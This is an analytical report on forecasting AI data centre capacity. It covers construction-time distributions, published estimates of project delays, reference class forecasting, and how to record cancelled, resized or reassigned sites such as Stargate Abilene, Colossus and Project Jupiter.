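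SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) studied 138 American projects scheduled for 2025 and recommends estimating an earliest, a median and a latest date for each project rather than a single date. It found that the median build time had fallen by five months. Its medians exclude extreme delays and Meta's tents. This is reasonable for describing a typical project, but a forecaster who needs the whole range has to include them.

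### A probability distribution for the remaining time

A forecast for one phase needs two ingredients. The first is G(t), the probability that a phase which does eventually open will open within t days of the stage it has reached. The second is q, the probability that it never opens. The probability that the phase is running after t days is then:

P(running by day t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

G gets narrower as a building passes each stage. In the tables above, the time from land clearing to first operation varied by almost three years between campuses, while the time from roof to operation varied by about three months. Installed cooling equipment narrows the range only a little further. Building 4 at Fairwater Atlanta started running 121 days after the first image that showed its cooling equipment in place, Building 3 at Abilene after 128 days, and the first building at Fairwater Wisconsin after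 202 days. A building is usually closer to opening when it looks complete from above and no construction work is left around it. Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene each took another 60 days from that point, and the Wisconsin building took 78.

There is less evidence about q. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports only one cancellation among 136 GW of projects that had cleared land. The cancelled project was a solar farm, and the total seems to include many power plants. Projects still under construction can be cancelled later, so the true rate must be higher. For a data centre that already has a roof, a few per cent is a reasonable guess.

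Buildings 6 and 7 at Amazon's Madison Mega Site illustrate the calculation as it would have been done on the day of the roof image.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Roof complete | 4 June 2026 | Epoch AI, from an image |
| Median time to operation | 225 days | Median of the other four intervals in the roof table |
| Spread (σ) | 0.30 | Illustrative |
| Chance of never opening (q) | 2% | Illustrative |

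Suppose the time to operation follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This shape suits construction times, which can run far over the median but cannot fall below zero. The other four intervals have a σ of only about 0.17, but four rough dates from one company are too few to justify such a narrow range.

1. The median date is 225 days after 4 June 2026, which is 15 January 2027.
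2. The 90% range comes from dividing and multiplying the median by e^(1.645 × 0.30), or 1.64. That gives 137 to 369 days, so the range runs from 19 October 2026 to 8 June 2027.
3. These dates assume that the buildings open at all. With the 2% chance that they never do, the median moves by only two days, but the late end of the range moves from 8 June to 4 July 2027.

If q were 5% or more, the range would have no latest date, because in the worst 5% of outcomes the phase would never open. It is therefore clearer to state q separately and give the range assuming the phase opens. Epoch AI's forecast of 1 March 2027 falls within the range, at about the 73rd percentile. The plain 150-day rule gives 1 November 2026, but under these assumptions the buildings have a 9% chance of opening by then.

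The distribution also has to change when a building fails to open. If an image from 5 December 2026, 184 days after the roof date, showed that the buildings were still not running (another illustrative assumption), the forecaster would discard every outcome before that day and rescale the rest:

P(opens by day t, given that it is not open on day 184) = (G(t) − G(184)) ÷ (1 − G(184))

About a quarter of the original distribution lies before day 184. After half a year of waiting, removing that part moves the median just over three weeks later, to 7 February 2027, and the 90% range to 11 December 2026 – 23 June 2027. The chance of never opening rises from 2% to about 2.7%. An image showing cooling units still in their early stages would justify a much larger change, as at New Carlisle.

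### What "operational" can mean

All these dates depend on which event counts as the start. Epoch AI notes that some companies count a site as operational when it has power, and others when the chips first come online. The operator must then test the chips and the network before the whole cluster can be used for a training run. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* defines operational capacity as the power a facility can already draw, even if it is not yet drawing that much.

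Oracle began delivering the first racks to Abilene in June 2025, and Epoch AI considers Building 1 to have been fully operational from about 26 September, roughly three months later. At the end of September, Crusoe called the first phase of the site "live". That phase also included Building 2, which Epoch AI considers operational from 24 December, twelve weeks after Crusoe's statement.

Images can also make a building seem operational before it is. Epoch AI had expected Buildings 3 and 4 to be running by 1 April 2026, and they looked complete from above. But Oracle wrote on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, which is only enough for the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*. In September, Oracle described six of the eight buildings as "delivered", which is ambiguous. Epoch AI assumes it means the chips were installed and ready to use,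 because Oracle owns the chips rather than the buildings.

A larger gap appeared at a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, run by the cloud company Nebius. Its first building reportedly started in October 2025. SynMax flew a thermal drone over it on 9 March 2026, at least 18 weeks after the reported date, and found every cooling unit on the roof cold. Globaia's copy of Epoch AI's data dates the building's chips to 15 April.

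The last step, from installed racks to a training run, can be short. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investment newsletter piece from Ambition Capital, puts it at 19 days for xAI, but that is the industry's fastest case and the source is weak. A forecast of training compute needs the date when the whole phase can be used for training, so a forecaster working from a company's announcement of first racks or first power should add about three months, with a range of perhaps one to five. Epoch AI's dates usually include the time to install the chips, so adding the full three months to them would count that time twice.

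## How often do AI data centre projects run late, and by how much?

Data centres often open later than their developers announced. Estimates from 2026 of the share running late range from 30% to 65%, but much of that is capacity nobody had started building. Large AI campuses already under construction also run late. In two finished projects for which the company had given a clear date, the delay was between three and seven months.

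### Four estimates from 2026

The most widely quoted estimate comes from Sightline Climate (2026), a market research firm now called Currence, which expected 30–50% of the capacity due worldwide in 2026 to be delayed past the end of the year. In April the Financial Times used SynMax's satellite images to estimate that about 40% of American projects due in 2026 would be more than three months late, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a white paper from the Oxford Smith School and the financial services firm Marex, concluded that only 35–50% of announced capacity arrives on time. In October the Financial Times published a count of at least 47 American projects in trouble, according to *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓* (Jeong, 2026), an article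 on a Korean news site.

| Estimate | Projects covered | What counts as late | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February 2026 | 140 projects worldwide due in 2026, 16 GW | Not online by the end of 2026 | 30–50% |
| SynMax for the Financial Times, April 2026 | American projects due in 2026 | More than three months behind the announced date | About 40% |
| Ansar and colleagues, April 2026 | Announced data centres of all kinds, mostly from 2024 | Not delivered on the original timeline | 50–65% |
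| Financial Times, October 2026 | Large American projects | Delayed, withdrawn or refused approval during 2026 | At least 47, out of an unstated total |

About 5 GW of Sightline's 16 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. The firm's delay range of 30–50% amounts to 4.8–8 GW, so all the delays could come from the announced projects, with none among those under construction. The range even looks low on the firm's own figures. A large data centre typically takes 12–18 months to build, so projects that had not started by February, which made up 69% of the capacity, would normally miss December. Either Sightline expected some very fast building or it suspected that its list missed some construction.

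Some delayed projects may never be built. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline was tracking only nine cancellations in February. But one of the firm's analysts told Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project won't be built. The firm's founders, Zou and Taylor, later wrote in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that about half of announced American capacity will never be built.

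Sightline's figures for 2025 are more useful because they describe outcomes. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% were late, according to Latitude Media (2026). A copy of Sightline's text published by TMIA (2026) gives the 26% as a share of capacity and adds that another 10% of projects quietly moved their dates. If the two groups do not overlap, roughly 36% missed their original date. The industry still grew quickly, with nearly 6 GW coming online in 2025. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 slipped, the remaining 8 GW would still be a record.

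These numbers have been repeated for months, sometimes as if they were new. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported them in July under the name Currence, with the same 777 projects, 16 GW and 5 GW as in February. A forecaster should count all these reports as one piece of evidence.

SynMax's estimate is based on images of the sites. Network World's *Almost 40% of data center projects will be late this year* (2026) explains that the Financial Times measured land clearing and foundations in the images, then checked them against statements and permits compiled by the research group IIR Energy. The estimate is a forecast, because most of the 2026 deadlines had not passed in April. It also depends on which deadline is used. SynMax notes that companies announce dates years ahead and then quietly shift them, so it records both the original date and the current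 one. Press accounts of the 40% figure do not specify which date it uses.

Three of the four buildings in SynMax's April article had median dates 184, 294 and 530 days later than announced, and the fourth had a median date 234 days earlier than announced. SynMax chose these buildings to advertise its service, so they do not represent the whole 40%.

The Oxford Smith School announced a white paper by Ansar and colleagues under the headline *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026), but the paper's text says that 35–50% arrive on time. Neither claim follows from the paper's table, in which delivered capacity ranges from 38% of expected capacity in Asia-Pacific to 70% in one of two European rows. The Asia-Pacific figure compares one firm's count for 2024 with the annual average of another firm's projection to 2030. The other European row, at 52%, compares nine months of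 deliveries with a full year's forecast. At the same pace, the full year would have reached about 70%. Ansar and colleagues also cite Sightline for the claim that half of 2026 projects may be late, so the paper doesn't independently confirm Sightline's estimate.

The October count contains the least information about delays. According to Jeong, a regulatory information firm compiled it from large projects only. It counts a site that lost a zoning vote the same as one that will open a few months late, and it can't be converted into a rate without the number of projects examined.

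### SemiAnalysis's rebuttal

*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis in June 2026, disputes the claim that half of the year's American data centre capacity would be late or cancelled. It traces the claim to a Bloomberg article of 1 April that used Sightline's data. Other outlets then repeated the claim in stronger terms, and *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open* (Wilkins, 2026) is typical.

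Knuhtsen and colleagues object mainly to the denominator, the capacity that Sightline lists as due in 2026. Sightline had about 12 GW due in the United States, with 5 GW of it under construction. SemiAnalysis's own satellite-based count had more than 5 GW under construction for the two largest hyperscalers alone. Knuhtsen and colleagues infer that Sightline mostly tracks large public announcements, many of them from inexperienced developers. Each speculative announcement adds first to the capacity due in 2026 and later to the late capacity, so it raises the late share without any change in actual construction.

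They give several examples:

- Energy Abundance announced Data City, a 5 GW campus with 300 MW due in 2026. Satellite images show no physical progress.
- APR Energy announced a 400 MW campus in Texas in June 2025, with a first phase in early 2026. At the time it was still looking for a developer and customers.
- Cloudburst planned 1.2 GW in San Marcos, Texas, but only 50 MW of it for 2026. Some public estimates treat the full 1.2 GW as due that year, which overstates the plan by a factor of 24.

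A second objection is that nearly all the supposedly late capacity was still at the announcement stage, so a careful forecaster would not have expected it in 2026. SemiAnalysis forecasts such projects for 2028 or later. It considers a project high-risk until it has at least two of secured land, a definite power source and approved permits, and preferably all three. Many projects never get that far. In Texas, the grid operator had received requests to connect more than 410 GW of large loads by April 2026, although the state's record peak demand is about 85 GW.

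Finally, Knuhtsen and colleagues point to the stability of their own forecast. Over six months, they changed their estimate of North American hyperscalers' self-built capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and their estimate for colocation (buildings that other companies own and rent out) by less than 5%.

The argument about the denominator is the strongest of these. It fits Sightline's own finding that most of the capacity due in 2026 had not been started, and Sightline's analyst told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. But the stability of a forecast is weak evidence about delays. SemiAnalysis had already allowed for the delays it expected, so a building could open a year after its announced date without changing the forecast. Gains at some sites can also offset losses at others. As further evidence of accuracy, Knuhtsen and colleagues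 cite their prediction that the cloud company CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. In June, that prediction matched CoreWeave's guidance, but the outcome was still six months away. SemiAnalysis and Sightline also sell competing data on this market.

SemiAnalysis acknowledges that real projects run late and attributes the delays to unrealistic announcements, inexperienced builders with optimistic schedules, and permits or local opposition that hold up well-funded projects. Experienced developers can also run late. Latitude Media reports that QTS, a large established developer that publishes the status of its projects, had about a quarter of its pipeline of nearly 5 GW still under construction after a promised completion date at the end of 2025.

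The companies that train frontier models do not rely only on experienced builders. The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg columnist's figure that first-time developers are building almost half of the American data centre pipeline. A forecaster therefore has to check who is building a site as well as who will use it.

### What the figures mean for sites under construction

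Sightline's 30–50% can't be used as the probability that a frontier campus with buildings already up will be delayed, because projects without any construction could account for all of it. The white paper's range mostly describes ordinary data centres from 2024, and the count of 47 is not a rate. SynMax's 40% is somewhat more relevant to such a campus because it includes buildings that had reached the structural stage, but no published figures separate those from bare land. Sightline's 26% for 2025 is an observed rate, but it covers a mixture of large data centres and doesn't include how long the delays were.

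That leaves individual sites, where a forecaster can compare a company's date with later evidence.

| Site and phase | Company's date | Later evidence | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first 1 GW | About February 2026 | Reached on 15 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| Nebius, Vineland, first 50 MW | September 2025 | Finished between January and April 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Amazon Ridgeland, whole campus | 2027 | Epoch AI forecasts September 2028 | At least 8 months |
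| Project Jupiter, New Mexico, first operation | Late 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast 2029 | At least 2 years |

The Vineland range depends on what counts as finished. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate from images of the chillers that the 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026. Epoch AI's date for the chips is in mid-April. The developer had planned to build this phase in four months. Late deliveries delayed it by two months, and fitting the electrical and cooling equipment then took much longer than putting up the shell.

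Four sites are far too few to estimate how often projects run late, and analysts write more about late projects than punctual ones. Stargate Abilene was on track in April 2026, according to Delfineo's *US data-centre delays threaten to choke AI expansion* (2026), a summary of the Financial Times article. Epoch AI estimates that the site's last two buildings opened around the start of November. The two finished phases slipped by months because of construction and installation, while the multi-year slip at Project Jupiter comes from its power supply.

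### Shackelford and Milam

The Financial Times singled out two Texas campuses meant for OpenAI. The one in Shackelford County is planned to have ten buildings and 1.4 GW of capacity, with Oracle supplying the chips. In images from early April 2026, crews had cleared land for six of the buildings, but construction was visible on only one. SynMax thought the first building could be ready in December 2026 at the earliest, while comparable projects pointed to late 2027, according to Delfineo. At the 1.2 GW campus in Milam County, the images also showed just one building under construction.

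Tom's Hardware gives the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the whole of Shackelford. That is probably the date for the first building, since state filings put the tenth in May 2028. If so, SynMax's earliest date for the first building would be just in time, and the date based on comparable projects would be about a year late. The first structure was up by early April 2026. Adding the 413-day interval that SynMax used for three other buildings gives an opening date of late May 2027 at the latest, which is between SynMax's earliest date and the one based on comparable projects.

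All the companies denied that they were late. OpenAI said its construction programme was on schedule, Oracle said that every site it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time", and the developer SB Energy said that Milam was on pace to be among the fastest data centres of its kind. None of the statements that Tom's Hardware quotes includes a date. "On schedule" may also refer to a revised schedule. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) reports that in December 2025, four months before the denials, Oracle had moved several OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028. Those sites could meet their new dates and still be a year behind the original ones, though MEED does not name them.

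Later news does not settle the dispute, because it does not show how many buildings were standing by late 2026. In October, Jeong reported power and permit problems at some Stargate sites but did not name either county. Jeong also reported that SB Energy had postponed or shelved its stock market listing. A forecaster who has only the April images should put most of the probability for Shackelford's first building in 2027 and get a new image before counting any capacity at either site as running.

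### Causes that help to predict slip

A cause of delay is useful to a forecaster if signs of it appear before the announced date passes. Power is the most useful, because permits and regulators' decisions are usually public and the delays can be very long. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) puts typical data centre construction at 18–36 months but the timeline for the grid at 5–10 years. Ansar and colleagues give an American average of more than four years from connection request to operation, but their source mainly concerns solar, wind and storage projects, so the figure is a poor guide to data centres.

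Project Jupiter, which STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle, shows how early the signs can appear. The public schedule had the campus operating in late 2026 on electricity from two gas plants of its own. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed the filings:

1. In March 2026, New Mexico's environment department postponed its decision on the plants' air permits to July and ordered a public hearing, after about 7,155 comments.
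2. In the same month, the State Land Office refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land.
3. In April, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells. These pollute less but need the same pipeline.
4. In May, the federal energy regulator opened a full review of the pipeline, which ruled out its planned opening in August.

In June, Oracle still told investors it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expected 2029. Later events support SemiAnalysis's estimate. According to Jeong, Oracle warned its project partners in September that power might be late but kept its delivery date. The Week reports that after regulators blocked the pipeline, Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which is meant to protect a company from liability for events outside its control. By March, a forecaster reading the filings could have moved the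 site's expected date beyond 2026.

Equipment shortages are less useful for predicting delays at any one site. Large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive in 2025, according to an industry estimate that Ansar and colleagues cite, and some transformer components now take three to five years. But hyperscalers order long before construction and pay deposits to reserve a place in the queue, so a national shortage matters mainly for developers that have not yet ordered. A photograph showing transformers on the site is better evidence than the average wait.

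Labour shortages are harder to see from outside. Network World reports that two construction executives on OpenAI-linked projects told the Financial Times there were too few electricians and pipe fitters for all the sites under way. Remote sites can pay up to 30% more for labour. Because campuses compete for the same workers, one shortage can delay several at once, so their delays are correlated.

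Financial trouble can stop a project entirely, and it sometimes shows up first in contracts. In August 2026, Nvidia cut a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI project in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). Jeong reports a similar risk in West Virginia, where Anthropic might end a $45 billion contract with the developer Nscale if Nscale cannot raise the money or misses its delivery deadline. Both cases are reasons for a forecaster to raise the estimated chance that later phases never open, though neither shows that a building will be late.

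Local opposition mostly affects projects that are still seeking approval. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) puts the investment value of cancelled American projects that faced local opposition at $260 billion or more in 2026. Such dollar totals are a poor guide to near-term computing capacity, since a project can be cancelled years before it would have needed any chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that proposed bans are a poor guide too. Maine's legislature passed what would have been the first statewide ban before the governor vetoed it, but the state had less than 5 MW planned.

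Opposition became a larger risk after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, when candidates who favoured restrictions on data centres won races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives met the next day and discussed revising the computing capacity they expected for 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) attributes this account to one person familiar with the talks and notes that OpenAI had announced no cuts, postponements or cancellations. This evidence is too weak to justify removing any named site from a forecast.

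The elections probably matter more for later years. EconoTimes reports that most projects planned for 2027 were already progressing in November, and that those planned for 2028 or later are more exposed to new rules. In April, SynMax estimated that more than 60% of projects due in 2027 had not begun construction. These reports can both be true, because developers had seven months after April to start work. But a project that began after April 2026 has at most 20 months to open by the end of 2027, and construction usually takes 18–36 months. Many of these projects are therefore likely to slip into 2028 even if no local rules change.

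### Reference class forecasting

A forecaster can also set aside the causes at a particular site and ask how similar projects turned out. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes the method in three steps:

1. Identify a class of similar past projects.
2. Find the distribution of outcomes in that class, for example how far each project ran over its budget.
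3. Use the distribution to predict the outcome of the new project.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory, and Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large construction projects, turned it into a planning tool. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg describes a class of 172 completed roads. The cost overrun was at most 10% in 40% of them, and at most 32% in 80% of them. A planner who accepts a 20% risk of going over budget would therefore add 32% to the estimate, and one who accepts a 50% risk would add 15%. *Should we build more large dams?* (2014), by Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, gives higher cost overruns for rail projects, with an average of 45%, a median of 40% and an 80th percentile of 57%.

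Those distributions are for cost, and a compute forecast needs delays. In Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom* (2025), Ansar says that nine out of ten data centre projects run late and that the average schedule overrun is 34%. His figures come from the records of Foresight Works, a scheduling software company he co-founded. *The Data Center Delivery Problem* (2026), from the software company nPlan, reports that 60% of data centre projects slip by more than three months. Both companies profit from the belief that projects run late, and their underlying data are private.

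Ansar's two numbers are enough for a rough distribution. Suppose that the ratio of actual to planned build time is lognormal, with a 90% chance of exceeding 1 and a mean of 1.34. The median ratio is then 1.31 and σ is 0.21. For a building that a company plans to finish in 24 months, the distribution gives:

| Percentile | Actual ÷ planned time | Result for a 24-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.93 | 2 months early |
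| 50th | 1.31 | 7 months late |
| 80th | 1.57 | 14 months late |
| 95th | 1.85 | 21 months late |

On this distribution, 77% of two-year projects would be more than three months late, compared with nPlan's 60% and SynMax's 40%. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, because an overrun measured against the first schedule includes every postponement, while one measured against a company's current date leaves out delays it has already admitted.

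### Do past overruns apply to repeated buildings?

The main argument against using such a class for AI campuses is that their builders repeat the same design many times. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) reports an average cost overrun of 12% for project types that consist largely of standard repeated units, compared with 54% for 19 other types. Abilene's eight buildings are nearly identical, and Amazon uses a standard building at several sites, so problems solved on the first building should cause less trouble on later ones.

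But the power supply is usually a one-off. A campus may have ten copies of a building and only one large substation, gas plant or pipeline. The pipeline delayed Project Jupiter, and the finished tents at Meta Prometheus are waiting for a power plant. It is therefore better to forecast the buildings and the power supply separately. For the buildings, the best reference class is the campus's own completed phases, once there are a few of them. For the power supply, it is other substations, plants or pipelines of the same kind. As in the 150-day rule, the start date is the later of the two forecast dates.

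*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* warns that adjusting the forecast for a project's special qualities can reintroduce the planners' optimism, and that only strong evidence justifies it. Several finished buildings of the same design at the same campus would be strong enough evidence, but a developer's confidence or its use of prefabricated parts would not. DataOne, the developer at Vineland, relied on prefabrication and still took 10–11 months for a phase planned to take four.

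Ansar's 34% is the average overrun against a developer's schedule, so it applies to a company's announced date. Epoch AI's dates often come from how long similar buildings actually took, so they already include ordinary delays, and adding 34% would count those delays twice.

Measuring delay as a percentage of the planned time works best for long schedules. Colossus 2 took about 1.3 times as long as planned to reach 1 GW, almost exactly the median of the distribution above. Vineland's first 50 MW took more than 2.5 times as long as planned, far beyond the 95th percentile, because a delay of a few months is a large fraction of a four-month plan. For a building that already has its roof, the number of days similar buildings took from that stage is a better guide than a percentage.

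## What should a forecast do when a project is resized, cancelled or given to another user?

A forecaster first has to work out whether the change affects the site's capacity, the world total, or the share that one developer can use. For example, when Anthropic took over Colossus 1 in mid-2026, Anthropic's and SpaceXAI's shares changed, but the site's capacity stayed at 276,000 H100e and the world total stayed the same.

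| Event | Site | World total | Developers' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company changes the size of a phase | Changes from that phase's start date | Changes by the same amount, less any chips that move elsewhere | Changes for the planned user |
| The forecaster corrects an estimate | Changes on every date that was wrong, including past ones | Changes only if it is a sum of sites | Change only if they come from site figures |
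| A company cancels a building | The building's capacity falls to zero | Falls by what the forecast had included, less any chips that move elsewhere | Falls for the planned user |
| Another company takes over the chips or the building | Same, unless the new company changes the design | Same as for the site | Capacity moves from one company to another |

After each change, the forecaster should save a new dated copy of the whole forecast, called a vintage, and leave the old copy unchanged.

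### Changes of plan and corrections

When a site's listed capacity changes, the developer may have changed its plans or the list's compiler may have corrected a mistake. On 10 April 2026, Epoch AI cut its figure for the planned capacity of Meta's Prometheus campus from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e, although Meta had not changed its plans. Epoch AI had assumed that five of the buildings held 129,000 H100 chips and that one tent was for AI. An industry expert said that the chips were not in those buildings and that the tent had another purpose. The H100s are presumably running somewhere else, so the correction lowers the total capacity of known sites but is no reason to lower an estimate of how many chips Meta owns.

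The figures for Prometheus needed another correction later in the year. In June, Epoch AI listed it as the world's largest AI data centre, with 760,000 H100 equivalents on 28 May. By October, Epoch AI had lowered its estimate for late May to 419,000 because several tents had not yet been running. It estimated 536,000 for the end of August. Someone who compared the May figure published in June with the August figure published in October would wrongly think that Meta had removed chips. To calculate growth, a forecaster should take both figures from the same vintage of the data.

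A bigger revision affected QTS Cedar Rapids, a site in Iowa with seven buildings under construction. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projected capacity from 3,669,000 to 2,251,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). This log of changes lists no change in the site's power. Construction was also well advanced, since images from late October showed three buildings that looked complete from outside and a roof on nearly 90% of the last one. Epoch AI had changed its assumptions about the chips:

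1. It cut the number of Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, from 325,400 to 196,800, and added 202,000 of the older B300.
2. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) gives the first phase 448 MW and 510,000 H100e, which matches 202,000 B300s at about 2.5 H100e each. The other 1,741,000 H100e then come from the Rubin chips, at about 8.8 each.
3. The old projection implies about 11.3 H100e for each Rubin chip.
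4. At 8.8 H100e per Rubin chip, replacing 128,600 of them with B300s removes about 630,000 H100e. The remaining fall of 790,000 comes from the lower speed assumed for each Rubin chip.

More than half of the cut is therefore not specific to Cedar Rapids, so a forecaster should check whether other sites with Rubin chips need the same correction.

On the same day, Epoch AI named Meta as the speculative owner and user of the chips, having previously listed neither. Epoch AI often infers chip types from the owner, so the guess about Meta may explain the B300s, which Meta was also installing at other sites that autumn. Epoch AI gives no reason in its log, but if the guess about Meta is wrong, the chip type may be wrong too. The revision lowers the total across sites at the end of 2027 by 1.4 million H100e but raises Meta's projected share. If the forecaster gives Meta an illustrative 60% chance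 of being the user, Meta gets 1.35 million H100e on average and 0.9 million remain unassigned.

When a site's H100e estimate changes a lot but its power estimate barely changes, the cause is usually a correction of this kind. At Huawei's Wuhu site, for instance, Epoch AI cut its estimate from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e on 6 November 2026, while its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

Epoch AI's log separates "revisions" from "buildout progress", but a revision can be real construction that Epoch AI learned about late. On 28 October, for example, the log listed a rise at Stargate Abilene from 509,000 to 764,000 H100e as a revision, although Oracle had delivered the buildings by 10 September. A forecaster should enter such a change on the date it happened and record separately when it became known.

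Capacity can also fall temporarily at a finished site. While SpaceXAI was replacing the chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers in autumn 2025, Epoch AI lowered its capacity estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored it from 7 November. A forecast should record this kind of change as a temporary reduction with a start and an end date.

### Cancelled leases and cancelled buildings

A company can drop its plans for a building without stopping construction. In September 2025, Oracle and OpenAI announced a possible 600 MW expansion near Stargate Abilene. The following March, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the companies had dropped the expansion after slow negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. In a statement, Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect" but, as Tom's Hardware points out,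 did not address whether the companies had dropped the expansion.

Three weeks after Bloomberg's report, Crusoe (2026) announced that it was developing the new campus for Microsoft, with two buildings that each have 336 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), updated on 25 July, projects 1,481,000 H100e there by November 2027. A forecaster who had deleted the expansion in early March would have had to put it back before the end of the month. Crews had been clearing the land since November 2025, which was a good reason to expect another tenant. When a tenant leaves a site where work has begun, it is better to keep the buildings in the forecast, mark the user as unknown, and raise both the expected delay and the chance that the buildings never open.

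The forecast needs a separate entry for OpenAI's side of the deal. *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (Babu and Singh, 2026) cites a source who told Reuters that the 600 MW would be built at another campus. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of compute infrastructure as saying the company had put the capacity "in other locations". Neither statement is evidence of an extra building. If the forecast already assigns the other campus to OpenAI at its full planned size, there is nothing to add, and OpenAI's total falls by the whole expansion. A permit or image showing additional buildings would justify a higher figure.

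When a company cancels a phase, the forecaster should subtract only the capacity the forecast had counted for it. A phase with capacity C and probability q of never opening adds (1 − q) × C to the average total after its start date. For example, a phase of 400,000 H100e with a q of 30% adds 280,000 H100e, so cancelling it lowers the average total by that amount.

Cancelling a project that nobody has started to build often leaves a forecast unchanged, because the forecast never counted it. MEED reports figures from the research firm GlobalData showing that, of 583 data centre projects announced in 2025, 526 had not reached construction by June 2026. GlobalData thought only 31 of those were highly likely to reach it. MEED also reports that the Stargate partners halted planned data centres in Britain and Norway. Epoch AI's June 2026 data included neither, so a forecast based on that data would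 not have changed.

### When a different company uses the chips

A forecast needs separate columns for the chips' owner and user. At Colossus 1, only the user changes, to Anthropic. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic put the site's capacity at more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started using them by 1 June, so the capacity counts towards Anthropic's share from that date.

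Renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic probably affected training less than the size of the site suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble using the site for its Grok models because the network was ageing, the chips were of different generations, and communication with two other campuses more than ten miles away was too slow. SpaceXAI therefore gave up capacity it could not easily have used for a large training run. Anthropic said the chips would serve its Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which is inference rather than training.

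The reassignment can also end. The contract that Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described in May was to run until May 2029, but either company could leave with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' later filings and found that the terms had changed:

| Term | June 2026 filing | October 2026 filing |
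|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Maximum total | About $44–46 billion | $120.5 billion |
| First date for giving notice | After three months | After January or March 2027, depending on the agreement |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

Anthropic's use of these chips is therefore fairly secure until spring 2027. For later dates, the forecast should give a probability that Anthropic still has them. SpaceX told regulators that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, so an early end to the contract would barely affect the world total.

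Shared sites are harder to record. The agreements also cover part of Colossus 2, and SpaceX reported in its stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that it was training Grok 5 there at the same time. The higher monthly payment suggests that Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 has grown, but a forecaster can't convert the payment into a number of chips without knowing the price of each type. SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Google as well, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. The forecaster can only estimate a range for each user's share of such a site, and the shares in every scenario must add up to no more than the site's capacity.

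Some apparent reassignments are corrections to the data. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI changed the chip owner at VNET's site in Ulanqab, China, from VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)" and listed no change in capacity. Epoch AI probably improved its guess about the owner, in which case the new name applies to earlier dates too.

### Where the chips for a late building go

When a building is late, the chips meant for it may go to another building that is ready. This is displacement, and it determines how much a delay at one site lowers the world total. To a first approximation:

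Running capacity = the smaller of (chips delivered) and (chips that powered buildings can hold)

Suppose that a building for 0.5 million H100e opens late. The other numbers here are also illustrative, in millions of H100e.

| What is scarce | Chips delivered | Room in powered buildings | Running before the delay | Running after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Powered buildings | 11 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

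If chips are scarce, the delay reduces spare data centre capacity from 1 million to 0.5 million H100e, and every chip can still run. If powered buildings are scarce, there is no spare capacity, so 0.5 million H100e of chips have to wait for space.

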